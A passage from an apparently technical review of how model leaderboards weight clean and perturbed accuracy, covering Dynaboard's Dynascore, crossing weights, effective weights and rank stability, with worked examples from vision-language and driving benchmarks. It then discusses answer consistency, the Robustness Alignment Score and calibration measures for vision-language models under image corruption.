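Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude that no ranking can satisfy everyone, because people value different properties of a model. They want leaderboards to publish the separate results and let each user weight them. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) does this for text-only language models. It measures performance (usually the F1 score, which is similar to accuracy), speed, memory use, fairness and robustness, and combines them into a *Dynascore*.

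The difficulty is that a gigabyte of memory and a point of F1 have no common unit. Ma and colleagues therefore estimate an exchange rate from the submitted models. They sort the $n$ models by performance and compare each with the next:

$$\mathrm{AMRS}(M) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\left|\frac{M(x_i) - M(x_{i+1})}{\mathrm{perf}(x_i) - \mathrm{perf}(x_{i+1})}\right|$$

AMRS stands for average marginal rate of substitution, a term from economics for how much of one good a person would give up for another. Dividing a measure by its rate converts it into points of performance, and the Dynascore is the weighted sum:

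$$\mathrm{Dynascore}(x) = \sum_M w_M\,\frac{M(x)}{\mathrm{AMRS}(M)}$$

Performance has a default weight of 0.5, and the other four measures share the rest equally. Ma and colleagues explain that equal weights for all five would favour useless models that are fast and need almost no memory. For sentiment analysis, the published results give an exchange rate of about 1.1 points of robustness per point of F1. Once the default weights are applied, a model has to gain more than four points of robustness to make up for one lost point of F1.

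Users can change the weights and see how the ranking changes. In one example, Ma and colleagues put more weight on speed and memory, and FastText, a small, fast model with an F1 of 53, moves above T5, which has an F1 of 73. FastText could be the right choice for someone who needs a model for a cheap device.

The exchange rates are the weak part because they are supposed to reflect what people would give up, but are calculated from what the submitted models achieve. If one model is better than the next on both measures, there is no trade-off between them, but the formula takes the absolute value of the difference and so treats it as a trade-off anyway. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and call the rates only a starting point.

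The method would work badly for clean and perturbed accuracy, which usually rise together. For the seven most accurate VLMs on Bench-C, with C as performance and P as the other measure, the exchange rate is 1.77, which amounts to a clean weight of 0.64 with equal default weights. Without Idefics3, the last of the seven, the rate falls to 0.82 and the clean weight to 0.45. Idefics3 has such a large effect because its clean accuracy is only 0.4 points below Molmo's, and the formula divides by that difference. C and P are also already in the same unit, so they don't need an exchange rate.

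Dynaboard's way of measuring robustness is another reason for users to be careful about giving robustness more weight. Dynaboard counts a model as robust if its predictions don't change when the text is paraphrased or contains typing errors. A baseline that always gives the same answer therefore gets a perfect robustness score of 100. On the positive-or-negative task, this baseline has a higher Dynascore than FastText, 57.9 to 57.4, although its F1 is 17 points lower.

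Because users can choose the weights, a company can look for the ones that put its own model first and advertise the result. A Dynascore therefore means little without its weights. Ma and colleagues ask people to report the weights along with the model's rank and the other models' scores.

Most buyers probably don't know whether they want a clean weight of 0.5 or 0.7. The people running a VLM leaderboard could instead ask them what share of their photos is bad and how much worse a mistake would be on a bad photo than on a clean one, then calculate $w$ from the answers. Buyers can check the first answer by looking through a few hundred of their photos.

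## How far rankings depend on the weights

A buyer who estimates the clean weight $w$ from a few hundred photos will get only a rough range, perhaps 0.6 to 0.8. If the same model comes first throughout that range, the exact value doesn't matter. This is easy to check for a weighted average of clean accuracy C and perturbed accuracy P, because two models can change places at most once as $w$ goes from 0 to 1.

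### The weight at which two models tie

Suppose model A leads model B by $a$ points on clean images, and B leads A by $b$ points on perturbed ones. The difference between their scores is

$$S_A - S_B = wa - (1-w)b,$$

which is zero at

$$w^* = \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

The *crossing weight* is the weight on clean images at which models A and B have the same weighted average score. If A leads by 6 points on clean images and B leads by 2 on perturbed ones, the crossing weight is 0.25. A ranks higher above that weight and B ranks higher below it. If one model leads on both sets of images, no weight between 0 and 1 can reverse their order.

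Among the seven most accurate VLMs on Bench-C, only two of the 21 pairs have a crossing weight. SAIL-VL-1.6 ranks above Phi-4 when $w$ is below 0.31 and above DeepSeek-VL2-Small when $w$ is below 0.46. It can therefore rank third, fourth or fifth, and the top two models keep their places at every weight.

Crossing weights are imprecise when two models' scores are close. The crossing weight between SAIL-VL and Phi-4 is 0.31. It would be 0.04 if SAIL-VL had scored one point lower on the corrupted images, and 0.47 if it had scored one point higher. One point is less than the standard error of either model's accuracy.

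### The driving contest at other weights

The weights matter more in the RoboSense contest on driving questions, which gives Phase 1 (clean images) a weight of 0.2 and Phase 2 (corrupted images) a weight of 0.8. Kong and colleagues publish both results for eleven teams, so anyone can recompute the ranking with other weights. The last five columns give each team's rank when Phase 1 has the weight at the top:

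| Team | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 (official) | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TQL | 63.41 | 60.40 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| UCAS-CSU | 66.14 | 56.75 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| AutoRobots | 57.17 | 58.35 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| CVML | 59.38 | 52.89 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| UQMM | 53.33 | 54.07 | 6= | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| The Second | 53.06 | 54.07 | 6= | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| ECNU | 50.39 | 54.28 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
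| onedrive | 58.25 | 50.86 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| TJJT | 42.66 | 54.58 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| AutoL | 52.53 | 51.11 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Collab. Robot Lab | 47.90 | 40.98 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 10 |

UCAS-CSU leads TQL by 2.73 points in Phase 1 and trails by 3.65 in Phase 2, so they tie when Phase 1's weight $w$ is 3.65/6.38 = 0.572. TQL therefore stays first unless Phase 1 gets almost three times its official weight. Second place is less secure, because AutoRobots overtakes UCAS-CSU when $w$ falls below 0.151. Fourth place changes three times as $w$ rises from 0 to the official weight, from TJJT to ECNU at 0.037, then to UQMM at 0.067 and CVML at 0.163.

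Of the 55 pairs of teams, 21 have a crossing weight. Counting crossings also gives the usual rank correlation for such comparisons, *Kendall's tau*, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in reversed order. For $m$ models without ties, the correlation between the rankings at two weights is

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{2n}{m(m-1)/2},$$

where $n$ is the number of crossing weights between them. Going from the official 0.2 to 0.5 reverses four pairs, for a tau of 0.85. Going down to 0.1 reverses five, for a tau of 0.82, although it is a much smaller step. The reason is that many teams have nearly the same Phase 2 score, so when Phase 2 counts for almost everything, a small contribution from Phase 1 is enough to reorder them.

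### Why Phase 1 and Phase 2 are not C and P

The phases are not a matched pair, so 0.2 is not a clean weight in the sense of the previous sections. The organisers' baseline model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scores 42.5 in Phase 1 and 43.7 in Phase 2, and corrupting the images is unlikely to have improved its score.

The questions changed between the phases. *RoboSense Track 1*, the RoboSense Challenge's code repository, lists 1,396 questions for Phase 1 and 2,453 for Phase 2. The Phase 2 set includes 104 questions about the corruption itself, which were easy because the baseline got 81.7% of them right and TQL got them all right. Without them, the baseline's Phase 2 score would be about 42.0, slightly below its Phase 1 score. TQL and UCAS-CSU would then swap places at a weight of 0.58 instead of 0.57, so these questions hardly affect the top of the ranking.

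The organisers also changed how they scored open answers. In Phase 1, a language model's grade was the whole score. In Phase 2, that grade counted for 80%, and two measures of word overlap with the reference answer, ROUGE-L and METEOR, counted for 10% each. A correct answer worded differently from the reference could therefore lose points in Phase 2 that it would have kept in Phase 1.

Teams could also change their systems between the phases. Wu and Luo (2025), in *Enhancing Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving through Task-Specific Prompting and Spatial Reasoning*, describe the UCAS-CSU entry, which used Qwen2.5-VL-72B with a separate prompt for each type of question. They report that their Phase 1 system scored 70.87 on the clean images and 58.96 when they first ran it on the Phase 2 data. They then rewrote prompts, added earlier video frames and had the model compare several hypotheses.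 These changes raised the Phase 2 score to 72.85, so the final scores for the two phases come from different systems.

Those figures are also much higher than the official 66.14 and 56.75. The largest difference is in the Phase 2 prediction questions, where Wu and Luo report 95.47 and the organisers report 51.45. UCAS-CSU's own figures would put it ahead of TQL in both phases, so no choice of $w$ could put TQL first. The organisers decided the contest using their own figures, which come from hidden test sets, but a discrepancy of this size matters more than any reasonable change in the weights.

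Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) make a better-matched comparison in *GWMDriveVLA*. They tested models that plan a car's path from camera images, using clean and corrupted images of the same 12,146 scenes for each model. The score, PDMS, goes from 0 to 100 and rewards progress, comfort and avoiding collisions. Seventeen of 55 pairs of models change order between the clean ranking and the ranking under artificial snow, giving a tau of only 0.38. Fu and colleagues conclude that a clean score does not predict the ranking under corruption.

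Snow alone gives a bleaker picture than the average of their five main corruptions (blur, dimming, motion blur, JPEG compression and noise). With that average as P, the published scores of eleven existing systems have 8 reversals in 55 pairs, for a tau of 0.71. ReCogDrive-8B ranks first of the eleven at any weight. Half of the reversals involve one model, AutoVLA, which is sixth on clean images and tenth on corrupted ones:

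| Clean weight | AutoVLA's rank |
|---|---|
| Above 0.88 | 6 |
| 0.40 to 0.88 | 7 |
| 0.15 to 0.40 | 8 |
| 0.14 to 0.15 | 9 |
| Below 0.14 | 10 |

Most readers would learn more from a published table of this kind than from a single rank. Someone who expects 30% of images to be bad can see that AutoVLA ranks seventh, and that it would still rank seventh if that estimate were moderately wrong.

### On the Pareto front but never first

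The winner under a weighted average is always on the Pareto front, but some models on the front win at no weight. Here are three invented models:

| Model | C | P |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 70 |
| D | 74 | 65 |

D never ranks first, even though no model beats it on both accuracies. It scores higher than A only when $w$ is below 5/11 (about 0.45) and higher than B only when $w$ is above 5/9 (about 0.56), and no weight meets both conditions.

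D does not have the highest weighted average at any choice of weights, because it lies just below the straight line from A to B on a plot of C against P. Points with the same weighted average also lie on a straight line, and moving that line outwards to higher averages always reaches A or B last. If D had a P above 66, it would lie outside the line from A to B and would win for a range of weights.

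D is still the right choice for a company that requires at least 62% accuracy on perturbed images and, within that limit, wants the highest clean accuracy it can get. A fails the requirement, and B has lower clean accuracy. A leaderboard with a slider for $w$ would never rank D first, so it should also mark the models on the front or let users set a minimum for each accuracy.

In the RoboSense table, only TQL and UCAS-CSU are on the front, and each wins over part of the range.

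### Nominal weight and effective weight

A component's effect on the ranking depends on both its weight in the formula, called its *nominal weight*, and how much the models differ on that component. If every model had the same P, the ranking would depend only on C, even with a clean weight of 0.01.

*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) examines how a component's weight can differ from its influence on the final score in indices that rank countries and universities. In its example, a dean scores staff by the plain average of publications, teaching and administrative work. If the publication scores have a variance of 7, the other two have a variance of 1, and the three are uncorrelated, publications account for 78% of the variance in the final score and each of the others for 11%. Standardising the scores corrects for unequal variances but not for correlations between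 components. If all three have equal variance, and teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other but none with publications, the squared correlation with the final score is 0.66 for teaching and for administration, and 0.23 for publications.

One way to measure a component's actual influence is the *effective weight*, which comes from earlier work on psychological tests. For the clean component of $S = wC + (1-w)P$ it is

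$$\varepsilon_C = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(wC,\,S)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)} = \frac{w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(C) + w(1-w)\,\mathrm{Cov}(C,P)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)},$$

with variances and covariances taken over the models in the ranking. The effective weights of the two components add up to 1.

The RoboSense scores give these effective weights for Phase 1:

| Nominal weight of Phase 1 | All 11 teams | Without the last-placed team |
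|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

The official and effective weights almost agree across all eleven teams because Collab. Robot Lab's very low Phase 2 score accounts for most of the variance in that phase. Among the other ten, the standard deviation is 6.8 points in Phase 1 and 3.0 in Phase 2, so Phase 1 has more influence than its official weight suggests. The two phases matter about equally from fourth place to tenth, where the weighted scores span 3.3 points in Phase 1 and 3.0 in Phase 2.

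Paruolo and colleagues measure a component's importance by the share of the index's variance that would disappear, on average, if that component were held fixed. They prefer this to effective weights, which can be negative and assume straight-line relationships. In the 2009 Human Development Index, life expectancy had a nominal weight of 33% and school enrolment 11%, but fixing either would have removed about 80% of the variance. The components of that index are all strongly correlated, and they write that in such cases "the weights are little more than cosmetic". The same is nearly true of C and P on Bench-C.

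Dividing C and P by their standard deviations before weighting them, to correct such a mismatch, is a mistake if $w$ comes from expected use. In that case $wC + (1-w)P$ is the share of questions that a model will get right, and the rescaled score would no longer measure that. Rescaling makes sense for the dean, whose components have no common unit.

Rescaling also makes the order of two models depend on which other models are included. If the RoboSense organisers had standardised the scores of all eleven teams and kept the weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the ranking would have been the same as with a Phase 1 weight of 0.156 on the original scores, and UCAS-CSU would have stayed second. Without Collab. Robot Lab, the equivalent weight would have been 0.100, and AutoRobots would have been second. The effective weight helps describe which test decides a ranking, but it isn't a reason to change a well-justified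 weight.

### The more the tests disagree, the more the weights matter

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) studies the same problem for benchmarks with up to 57 tasks. It treats tasks as voters and models as candidates, and examines how much an irrelevant change to the tasks can alter the result.

Their irrelevant change is to replace some of a task's correct answers with random ones. If a share $\alpha_j$ of the answers in task $j$ stays intact, model $i$'s score goes from $s_{ij}$ to

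$$\alpha_j s_{ij} + (1-\alpha_j)\,p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the score expected on the randomised answers. Because $p_j$ is the same for all models, their expected order within the task stays the same. But the differences between them shrink by the factor $\alpha_j$, which has the same effect on the overall ranking as giving the task less weight. If 30% of the clean answers in a two-part test were random, for example, an equally weighted average of C and P would rank models as if the clean weight were 0.41.

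Zhang and Hardt then search for the values of $\alpha_j$ that change the ranking most. They call the size of this change the benchmark's sensitivity and compare it with the benchmark's diversity, which is how much the tasks disagree about the order of the models. Diversity and sensitivity have a correlation of 0.96 across seven benchmarks that average scores, plus artificial ones included for comparison. GLUE, a set of fairly similar language tasks, has a diversity of 0.16, and the worst weights reverse 11% of the pairs of models. OpenLLM, whose tasks range from common sense to mathematics, has a diversity of 0.82, and the worst weights reverse 54%.

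These are extreme cases, since the search may randomise up to about 99% of a task's answers. When at least half of the answers in each OpenLLM task must stay intact, so that no task's weight is more than twice another's, the worst case is 13% of pairs. Even then, one of the 100 models moves about 45 places.

For C and P, this means that a ranking is most stable when the perturbed test adds the least to it. If P put the models in the same order as C, the weights wouldn't change the ranking, but there would be little reason to run P just to rank the models. Disagreement between tests doesn't prove that they measure different abilities. In Zhang and Hardt's comparison, the most diverse benchmark is one that gives every model a random score on every task. Small tests with noisy results also look diverse, because the noise makes their rankings disagree.

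Replacing scores with ranks to avoid the question of weights can make how two teams compare depend on which other teams entered. In the RoboSense table, TQL ranks second in the first phase and first in the second, for an average rank of 1.5, while UCAS-CSU ranks first and third, for an average of 2. If AutoRobots had not entered, UCAS-CSU would have ranked first and second and tied with TQL, although neither team's answers had changed. Zhang and Hardt show that Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting, applies to benchmarks that use only ranks. With three or more tasks, no such benchmark can rule out these effects and also meet a few other basic conditions. In more than half of the eleven rank-based benchmarks they tested, adding weaker models could move one of the top models by at least half of the possible distance.

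### Separating the weights from sampling error

A ranking can be completely stable under reweighting and still be due to chance. UQMM is never behind The Second at any weight, but its lead is 0.27 points in Phase 1 and zero in Phase 2. The contest repository also warns that grades for open answers can vary slightly when the same answers are graded again. A tester should therefore examine the two kinds of uncertainty separately:

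1. Before looking at the results, set a plausible range for $w$ from the likely share of bad images and the cost of errors on them.
2. Calculate all crossing weights in that range. Report each model's best and worst rank, and Kendall's tau between the main ranking and the rankings at both ends of the range.
3. If the score has more than two weights, for example one for each kind of perturbation, draw several thousand random sets of weights and report how often each model comes first, along with the range of its ranks.
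4. Go back to the main weights and bootstrap the questions, recalculating every score on each random resample. Keep all versions of a question and all models' answers to it together. Repeat this a few thousand times and report the ranges of ranks again.

The last step needs care if the questions come in groups. Fu and colleagues resample the 136 drives their scenes come from, rather than the 12,146 scenes, because scenes from one drive resemble each other. On Bench-C, one would resample the original questions rather than the corrupted images.

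For two models, it is possible to compare the two kinds of uncertainty directly. If $D$ is the gap between their scores, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(D) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_w\left(\mathbb{E}[D \mid w]\right)}_{\text{weights}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\left[\mathrm{Var}(D \mid w)\right]}_{\text{questions}}.$$

TQL's lead over UCAS-CSU is $3.65 - 6.38w$ points. If all weights between 0.1 and 0.3 are equally plausible, the lead has a standard deviation of 0.4 points from the choice of weight. The standard deviation from sampling error is about 1.2 points if the questions are independent and the two teams' answers are unrelated, and probably somewhat less because hard questions tend to be hard for everyone. Sampling error therefore matters more over this range, but if all weights from 0 to 1 are equally plausible, the choice of weight matters more, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points.

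At the official weight, TQL's 2.4-point lead is about twice the sampling error, so it is probably real. UCAS-CSU's 0.5-point lead over AutoRobots is not convincing, even if everyone agrees on the weight.

Fu and colleagues' own model, DriveBase+, has a clearer lead. It beats ReCogDrive-8B by 0.36 points on clean images (95% interval 0.13 to 0.60) and by 0.67 points on the average of clean images and nine corruptions (95% interval 0.44 to 0.90). That average gives clean images a weight of one tenth. Any clean weight from 0.1 to 1 gives a mixture of these two results, so DriveBase+ stays ahead by more than chance would explain throughout that range.

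Testing a ranking only with random weights can make it seem more certain than it is. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Hybrid-K Ensemble Selection for Cervical Cytology Classification*, used an equally weighted score of eight measures to choose among image classifiers and combinations of them. The pair of classifiers they chose also ranked first under 96.8% of 5,000 random sets of weights, and it stayed first when they left out any one measure. Yet its advantage over the best single classifier was not statistically significant on any measure.

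Random sets of weights also tend to be fairly even. If all sets are equally likely, only 6% give one of eight measures more than half of the weight. A model that wins in 97% of the draws could still be the wrong choice for a clinic that cares almost entirely about one measure, so sampling around weights that real users might choose is better.

*CaVe-VLM-CoT* (Rao, Raza and Ramachandram, 2026) analyzes how sensitive its overall score is to the weights. The score combines accuracy (with a weight of 0.4), two measures of how well a model cites its evidence (0.2 each) and two of how well that evidence supports its reasoning and its answer (0.1 each). It doesn't involve perturbed images, but a crossing weight can still be calculated. On 1,000 science questions, a VLM working alone gets 73.0% right and scores 0.314 overall. With document retrieval added, it gets 70.4% right and scores 0.404. If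 the other four measures keep their proportions, the crossing weight for accuracy is about 0.87. Retrieval is therefore better for a reader who cares even moderately about evidence, but the overall score is the wrong guide for one who wants only correct answers.

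## What accuracy does not show: changed answers and misplaced confidence

Clean accuracy C and perturbed accuracy P measure how often a model is right, but not which questions it gets right. Two models with the same C and P can therefore differ widely in how many of their answers change when the images are perturbed. C and P also leave out the model's confidence, which matters to anyone who wants the model to refer images it is unsure about to a person.

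### Four outcomes for each question

A question can be right or wrong on the clean image and right or wrong on the perturbed one. Sui and colleagues give the share of each combination on Bench-C, over all 13 VLMs and 95 corrupted conditions:

| | Right on corrupted image | Wrong on corrupted image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on clean image | 39.9% | 12.0% | 52.0% |
| Wrong on clean image | 4.8% | 43.2% | 48.0% |
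| Total | 44.7% | 55.3% | 100% |

C and P are the overall percentages of right answers, 52.0% and 44.7%. The drop of 7.2 points is the 12.0% of answers that became wrong minus the 4.8% that became right. In total, 16.9% of answers changed between right and wrong, but C and P would be the same if as few as 7.2% or as many as 96.7% had changed. Retention calculated from these totals is 0.86, but only 77% of the models' originally right answers stayed right.

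These rates are high partly because Bench-C contains questions whose answers change easily. Saxena and colleagues counted changed answers on questions that were not selected for this tendency. On MMMU-Pro, evening out the distribution of brightness in an image lowers the average accuracy of nine VLMs by only 0.1 points, but it changes 2.7% of answers from right to wrong and 2.6% from wrong to right.

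### Answer consistency

*Answer consistency* is the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer to the clean and the perturbed image, whether or not that answer is correct:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}(T(I_i), Q_i) = \hat{y}(I_i, Q_i)\right]$$

Consistency also counts changes from one wrong answer to another. Average consistency on Bench-C is 76.2%, so 23.8% of answers changed, including about 7% that were wrong both before and after the change.

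Like Dynaboard's robustness measure, consistency gives a perfect score to a model that always gives the same answer. Emu3-Chat has the lowest accuracy on Bench-C but the third-highest consistency, 79.6%. Since it gets only 31.1% right on corrupted images, at least 48% of its answers must be wrong and the same as on the clean images. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model that always writes poor captions can look very consistent on their captioning benchmark.

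Measured consistency also depends on how many perturbed versions of each image the tester tries. Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, made barely visible changes to the exposure of images in physics questions. The answer changed for 9.6% of questions with GPT-5.5 and 21.7% with Claude Opus 4.8, although both models got more than 90% right on the original images. But each image had 15 altered versions, and a question seems to count as changed if any one of them altered the answer. If so, the average chance that a single altered version changes GPT-5.5's answer could be from 0.6% to 9.6%. Some of the changes may be random variation between runs, which a tester could measure by submitting the original image 15 times.

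### The Robustness Alignment Score

A model can give the same answer after an image is corrupted but be much less sure of it. To capture this, the *Robustness Alignment Score* (RAS) from Sui and colleagues compares the probability $p_k$ that a model gives to each of the $K$ options before and after corruption, in three steps.

The calculation starts with normalised entropy, which is 0 if one option has all the probability and 1 if all options are equally likely:

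$$H(p) = -\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

The next quantity is the gap between confidence and correctness. Confidence is the probability of the model's top option, and correctness is 1 or 0:

$$J(p) = \left|\mathbf{1}[\text{top option is correct}] - \max_k p_k\right|$$

A right answer with 70% confidence has a gap of 0.30, and a wrong one with 70% confidence has a gap of 0.70. With $\Delta$ for the value on the corrupted image minus the value on the clean one, and $[x]_+$ for $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise, the score is

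$$\mathrm{RAS} = -\Delta J - [\Delta J]_+[-\Delta H]_+ - [\Delta H]_+[-\Delta J]_+.$$

A growing gap lowers the score. The middle term penalizes overconfidence when the gap grows and the model becomes more decisive. The last term penalizes hesitation when the gap shrinks but the model becomes less decisive. RAS ranges from −2 to 1, and higher is better.

Suppose the correct option is A and the model gives the four options probabilities of 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 on the clean image. Then $H$ = 0.68 and $J$ = 0.30. Here are three possible results on the corrupted image:

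| Result | Probabilities | $\Delta H$ | $\Delta J$ | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident error | 0.05, 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 | −0.25 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Hesitant error | 0.30, 0.40, 0.15, 0.15 | +0.26 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Weaker right answer | 0.45, 0.35, 0.10, 0.10 | +0.18 | +0.25 | −0.25 |

The confident error scores −0.55 minus a penalty of 0.55 × 0.25. Both errors count equally in accuracy, but the confident one has a far lower RAS, which is sensible. However, the weaker right answer also has a lower RAS than the hesitant error, because a right answer with less than 50% confidence has a larger gap than a wrong answer with the same confidence.

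The hesitation penalty can also be misplaced. If a model goes from the confident error to the hesitant one, it is still wrong but less confident, as a user would want. Its RAS is 0.22, about half of what it would be without the penalty.

### Why the most accurate model has the worst score

Qwen2.5-VL, the most accurate model on Bench-C, has the worst RAS of the 13, and mPLUG-Owl3 has the best. The last two columns are averages over the questions that each model originally got right or wrong:

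| Model | P | Consistency | RAS | Originally right | Originally wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 41.6 | 80.0 | −0.049 | −0.131 | +0.023 |
| Emu3-Chat | 31.1 | 79.6 | −0.057 | −0.170 | +0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.2 | 75.3 | −0.118 | −0.199 | +0.045 |

Most of the difference in RAS between Emu3-Chat and Qwen2.5-VL comes from clean accuracy. Corruption usually lowers the score on questions a model originally got right, and Qwen2.5-VL has almost twice as many of those. If both models had originally got 52% right, the Bench-C average, and their scores within the originally right and originally wrong groups had stayed the same, Qwen2.5-VL would have a RAS of −0.082 and Emu3-Chat −0.086.

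RAS therefore ranks models in nearly the same order as the drop in accuracy. The rank correlation is 0.96, and no model moves by more than two places. About 79% of the average RAS comes from answers that changed between right and wrong, which the four-way table already counts. RAS is more useful for finding individual cases, such as errors that a model makes with growing confidence. Sui and colleagues advise against using it as a replacement leaderboard.

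Relying on option probabilities also limits RAS. Sui and colleagues use these probabilities to compare a model with itself and warn that they are not comparable across model families. One family's probabilities may be more extreme than another's even when their models choose the same answers, which alone would change their scores. Many closed models also don't provide option probabilities. A tester can estimate them by asking the same question many times with some randomness and counting the answers. For Qwen3-VL-Plus, this gave a RAS of −0.036, against −0.037 from the model's own probabilities. The close match is encouraging, but the check covered only 100 questions and one type of corruption.

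### How a worse image can raise accuracy

Xing and colleagues found that VLMs sometimes answer more accurately when images are degraded, which they call the *visual quality paradox*. They tested three models on images with noise, two kinds of blur, snow and fog. On MathVista, a set of mathematics questions with images, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy rose from 23.3% to an average of 24.4% when the images were degraded. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy fell by 4.6 points on the same test, and all three models got worse at reading text in photos.

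Xing and colleagues suggest that degradation can remove distracting detail and help a model focus on the relevant part of the image. They found that LLaVA-1.5's attention over ScienceQA images generally becomes more concentrated as the degradation gets more severe. This is only indirect evidence, since attention can concentrate on the wrong part of the image. On the ScienceQA questions with images, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rises slightly under noise and blur but falls by more than a point under snow and fog.

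Sui and colleagues attribute such gains to unstable answers rather than reliable correction. As severity increases on Bench-C, RAS improves for questions the models originally got wrong, but worsens by more for those they got right.

The four-way table shows how fluctuation could raise accuracy without the model using the image any better. On Bench-C, corruption turns 23.2% of right answers wrong and 10.0% of wrong answers right. A model with those rates would gain accuracy whenever its clean accuracy was below about 30%, because it would have enough wrong answers for the corrected ones to outnumber the newly wrong ones. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy of 23.3% on MathVista is in that range.

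Fluctuation seems the better explanation for small gains by weak models, but the Bench-C pattern doesn't rule out the other explanation. Any random change to answers would raise accuracy on questions the model had answered wrongly and lower it on questions it had answered correctly. A more direct test would add a different random noise pattern of the same strength and check whether the model gets the same questions right again.

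### Multiplying retention by calibration

Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, put confidence into a combined score. They use *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average difference between how confident a model is and how often it is right. The tester sorts answers into bins by confidence and computes

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\right|,$$

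where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, and $\mathrm{acc}_b$ and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ are their accuracy and average confidence. If a model is right on 60% of the answers that it gives with 90% confidence, that bin has an error of 0.30. The combined score, published in November 2026, is retention times one minus the calibration error:

$$\frac{A_{\text{adverse}}}{C}\,(1 - \mathrm{ECE})$$

These are the results for four models on 2,000 questions (retention follows from the published accuracies):

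| Model | C | Adverse accuracy | Retention | ECE | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 92.7 | 59.9 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 94.2 | 54.8 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.491 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 93.9 | 48.6 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.361 |
| LLaVA-Interleave-0.5B | 92.5 | 41.3 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.357 |

Adverse accuracy differs from P. It gives equal weight to degraded images, misleading documents mixed in with a correct one, and a document that contradicts the image, so two thirds of its weight falls on cases with false text.

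Even the image results aren't a paired test, because the model gets a correct document containing the answer in the clean condition but no document in the blur and cropping conditions. Some of the loss may come from removing the document. Given the correct document and a heavily blurred image, InternVL3 answers 97% of questions correctly, compared with 92.7% when the image is clear.

The coefficient ranks the four models in the same order as adverse accuracy but changes the distances between them. LLaVA-1.6's adverse accuracy is 7.3 points higher than the 0.5B model's, and its clean accuracy is also slightly higher, yet their coefficients are almost equal. At LLaVA-1.6's level, reducing calibration error from 0.30 to 0.20 raises the coefficient about as much as adding seven points of adverse accuracy. Basavaraj and Chandel don't derive this weighting from any use of the models. Like retention,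 the coefficient falls when a model improves only on clean inputs.

### Confidence inside the score or beside it

A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) even if its confidence doesn't help users find mistakes. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence has an ECE of zero, but users can't use its confidence to tell which answers are wrong. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* found nearly this behaviour in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose confidence was constant at about 0.999 on one large set of image questions.

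The usual measure of whether confidence can identify errors is *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compares two kinds of confidence in Qwen2-VL-2B on photos of food. Under strong glare, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69, while the average probability of the words in its answer had an AUROC of 0.91. Other comparisons in the study are less convincing. On clean images, for example, the figures are 0.49 and 0.92, but the model got only one of 100 questions wrong, so both figures depend on that single error.

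Severe darkness is the most worrying case, because accuracy fell from 99% to 22% while stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and word probability by 0.06. Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro likewise found in *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) that three larger VLMs gave worse estimates of their own uncertainty as corruption became more severe. Ferdous also tried rescaling the confidence values, a standard repair. This reduced ECE on clean images from 0.090 to 0.002 but raised it from 0.650 to 0.756 in severe darkness. A developer could use such rescaling to improve the coefficient on mild conditions without correcting any answers.

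The measures can also move in opposite directions. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, report accuracy, ECE and AUROC side by side for five models. Their AUROC uses an uncertainty score that also considers how much the image contributed to the answer. These are two of the models on 1,117 driving questions:

| Model and images | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
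|---|---|---|---|
| DriveFusionQA-4B, clean | 35.3 | 0.238 | 0.616 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B, glare | 36.4 | 0.220 | 0.549 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B, clean | 50.0 | 0.191 | 0.517 |

Under glare, DriveFusionQA's accuracy and calibration both improve slightly, so a score of retention × (1 − ECE) would rise from 0.76 to 0.80. But the model's uncertainty gets worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, which is what AUROC measures. Alpamayo has the highest accuracy and the lowest calibration error of the five models on clean images, but its AUROC is close to chance.

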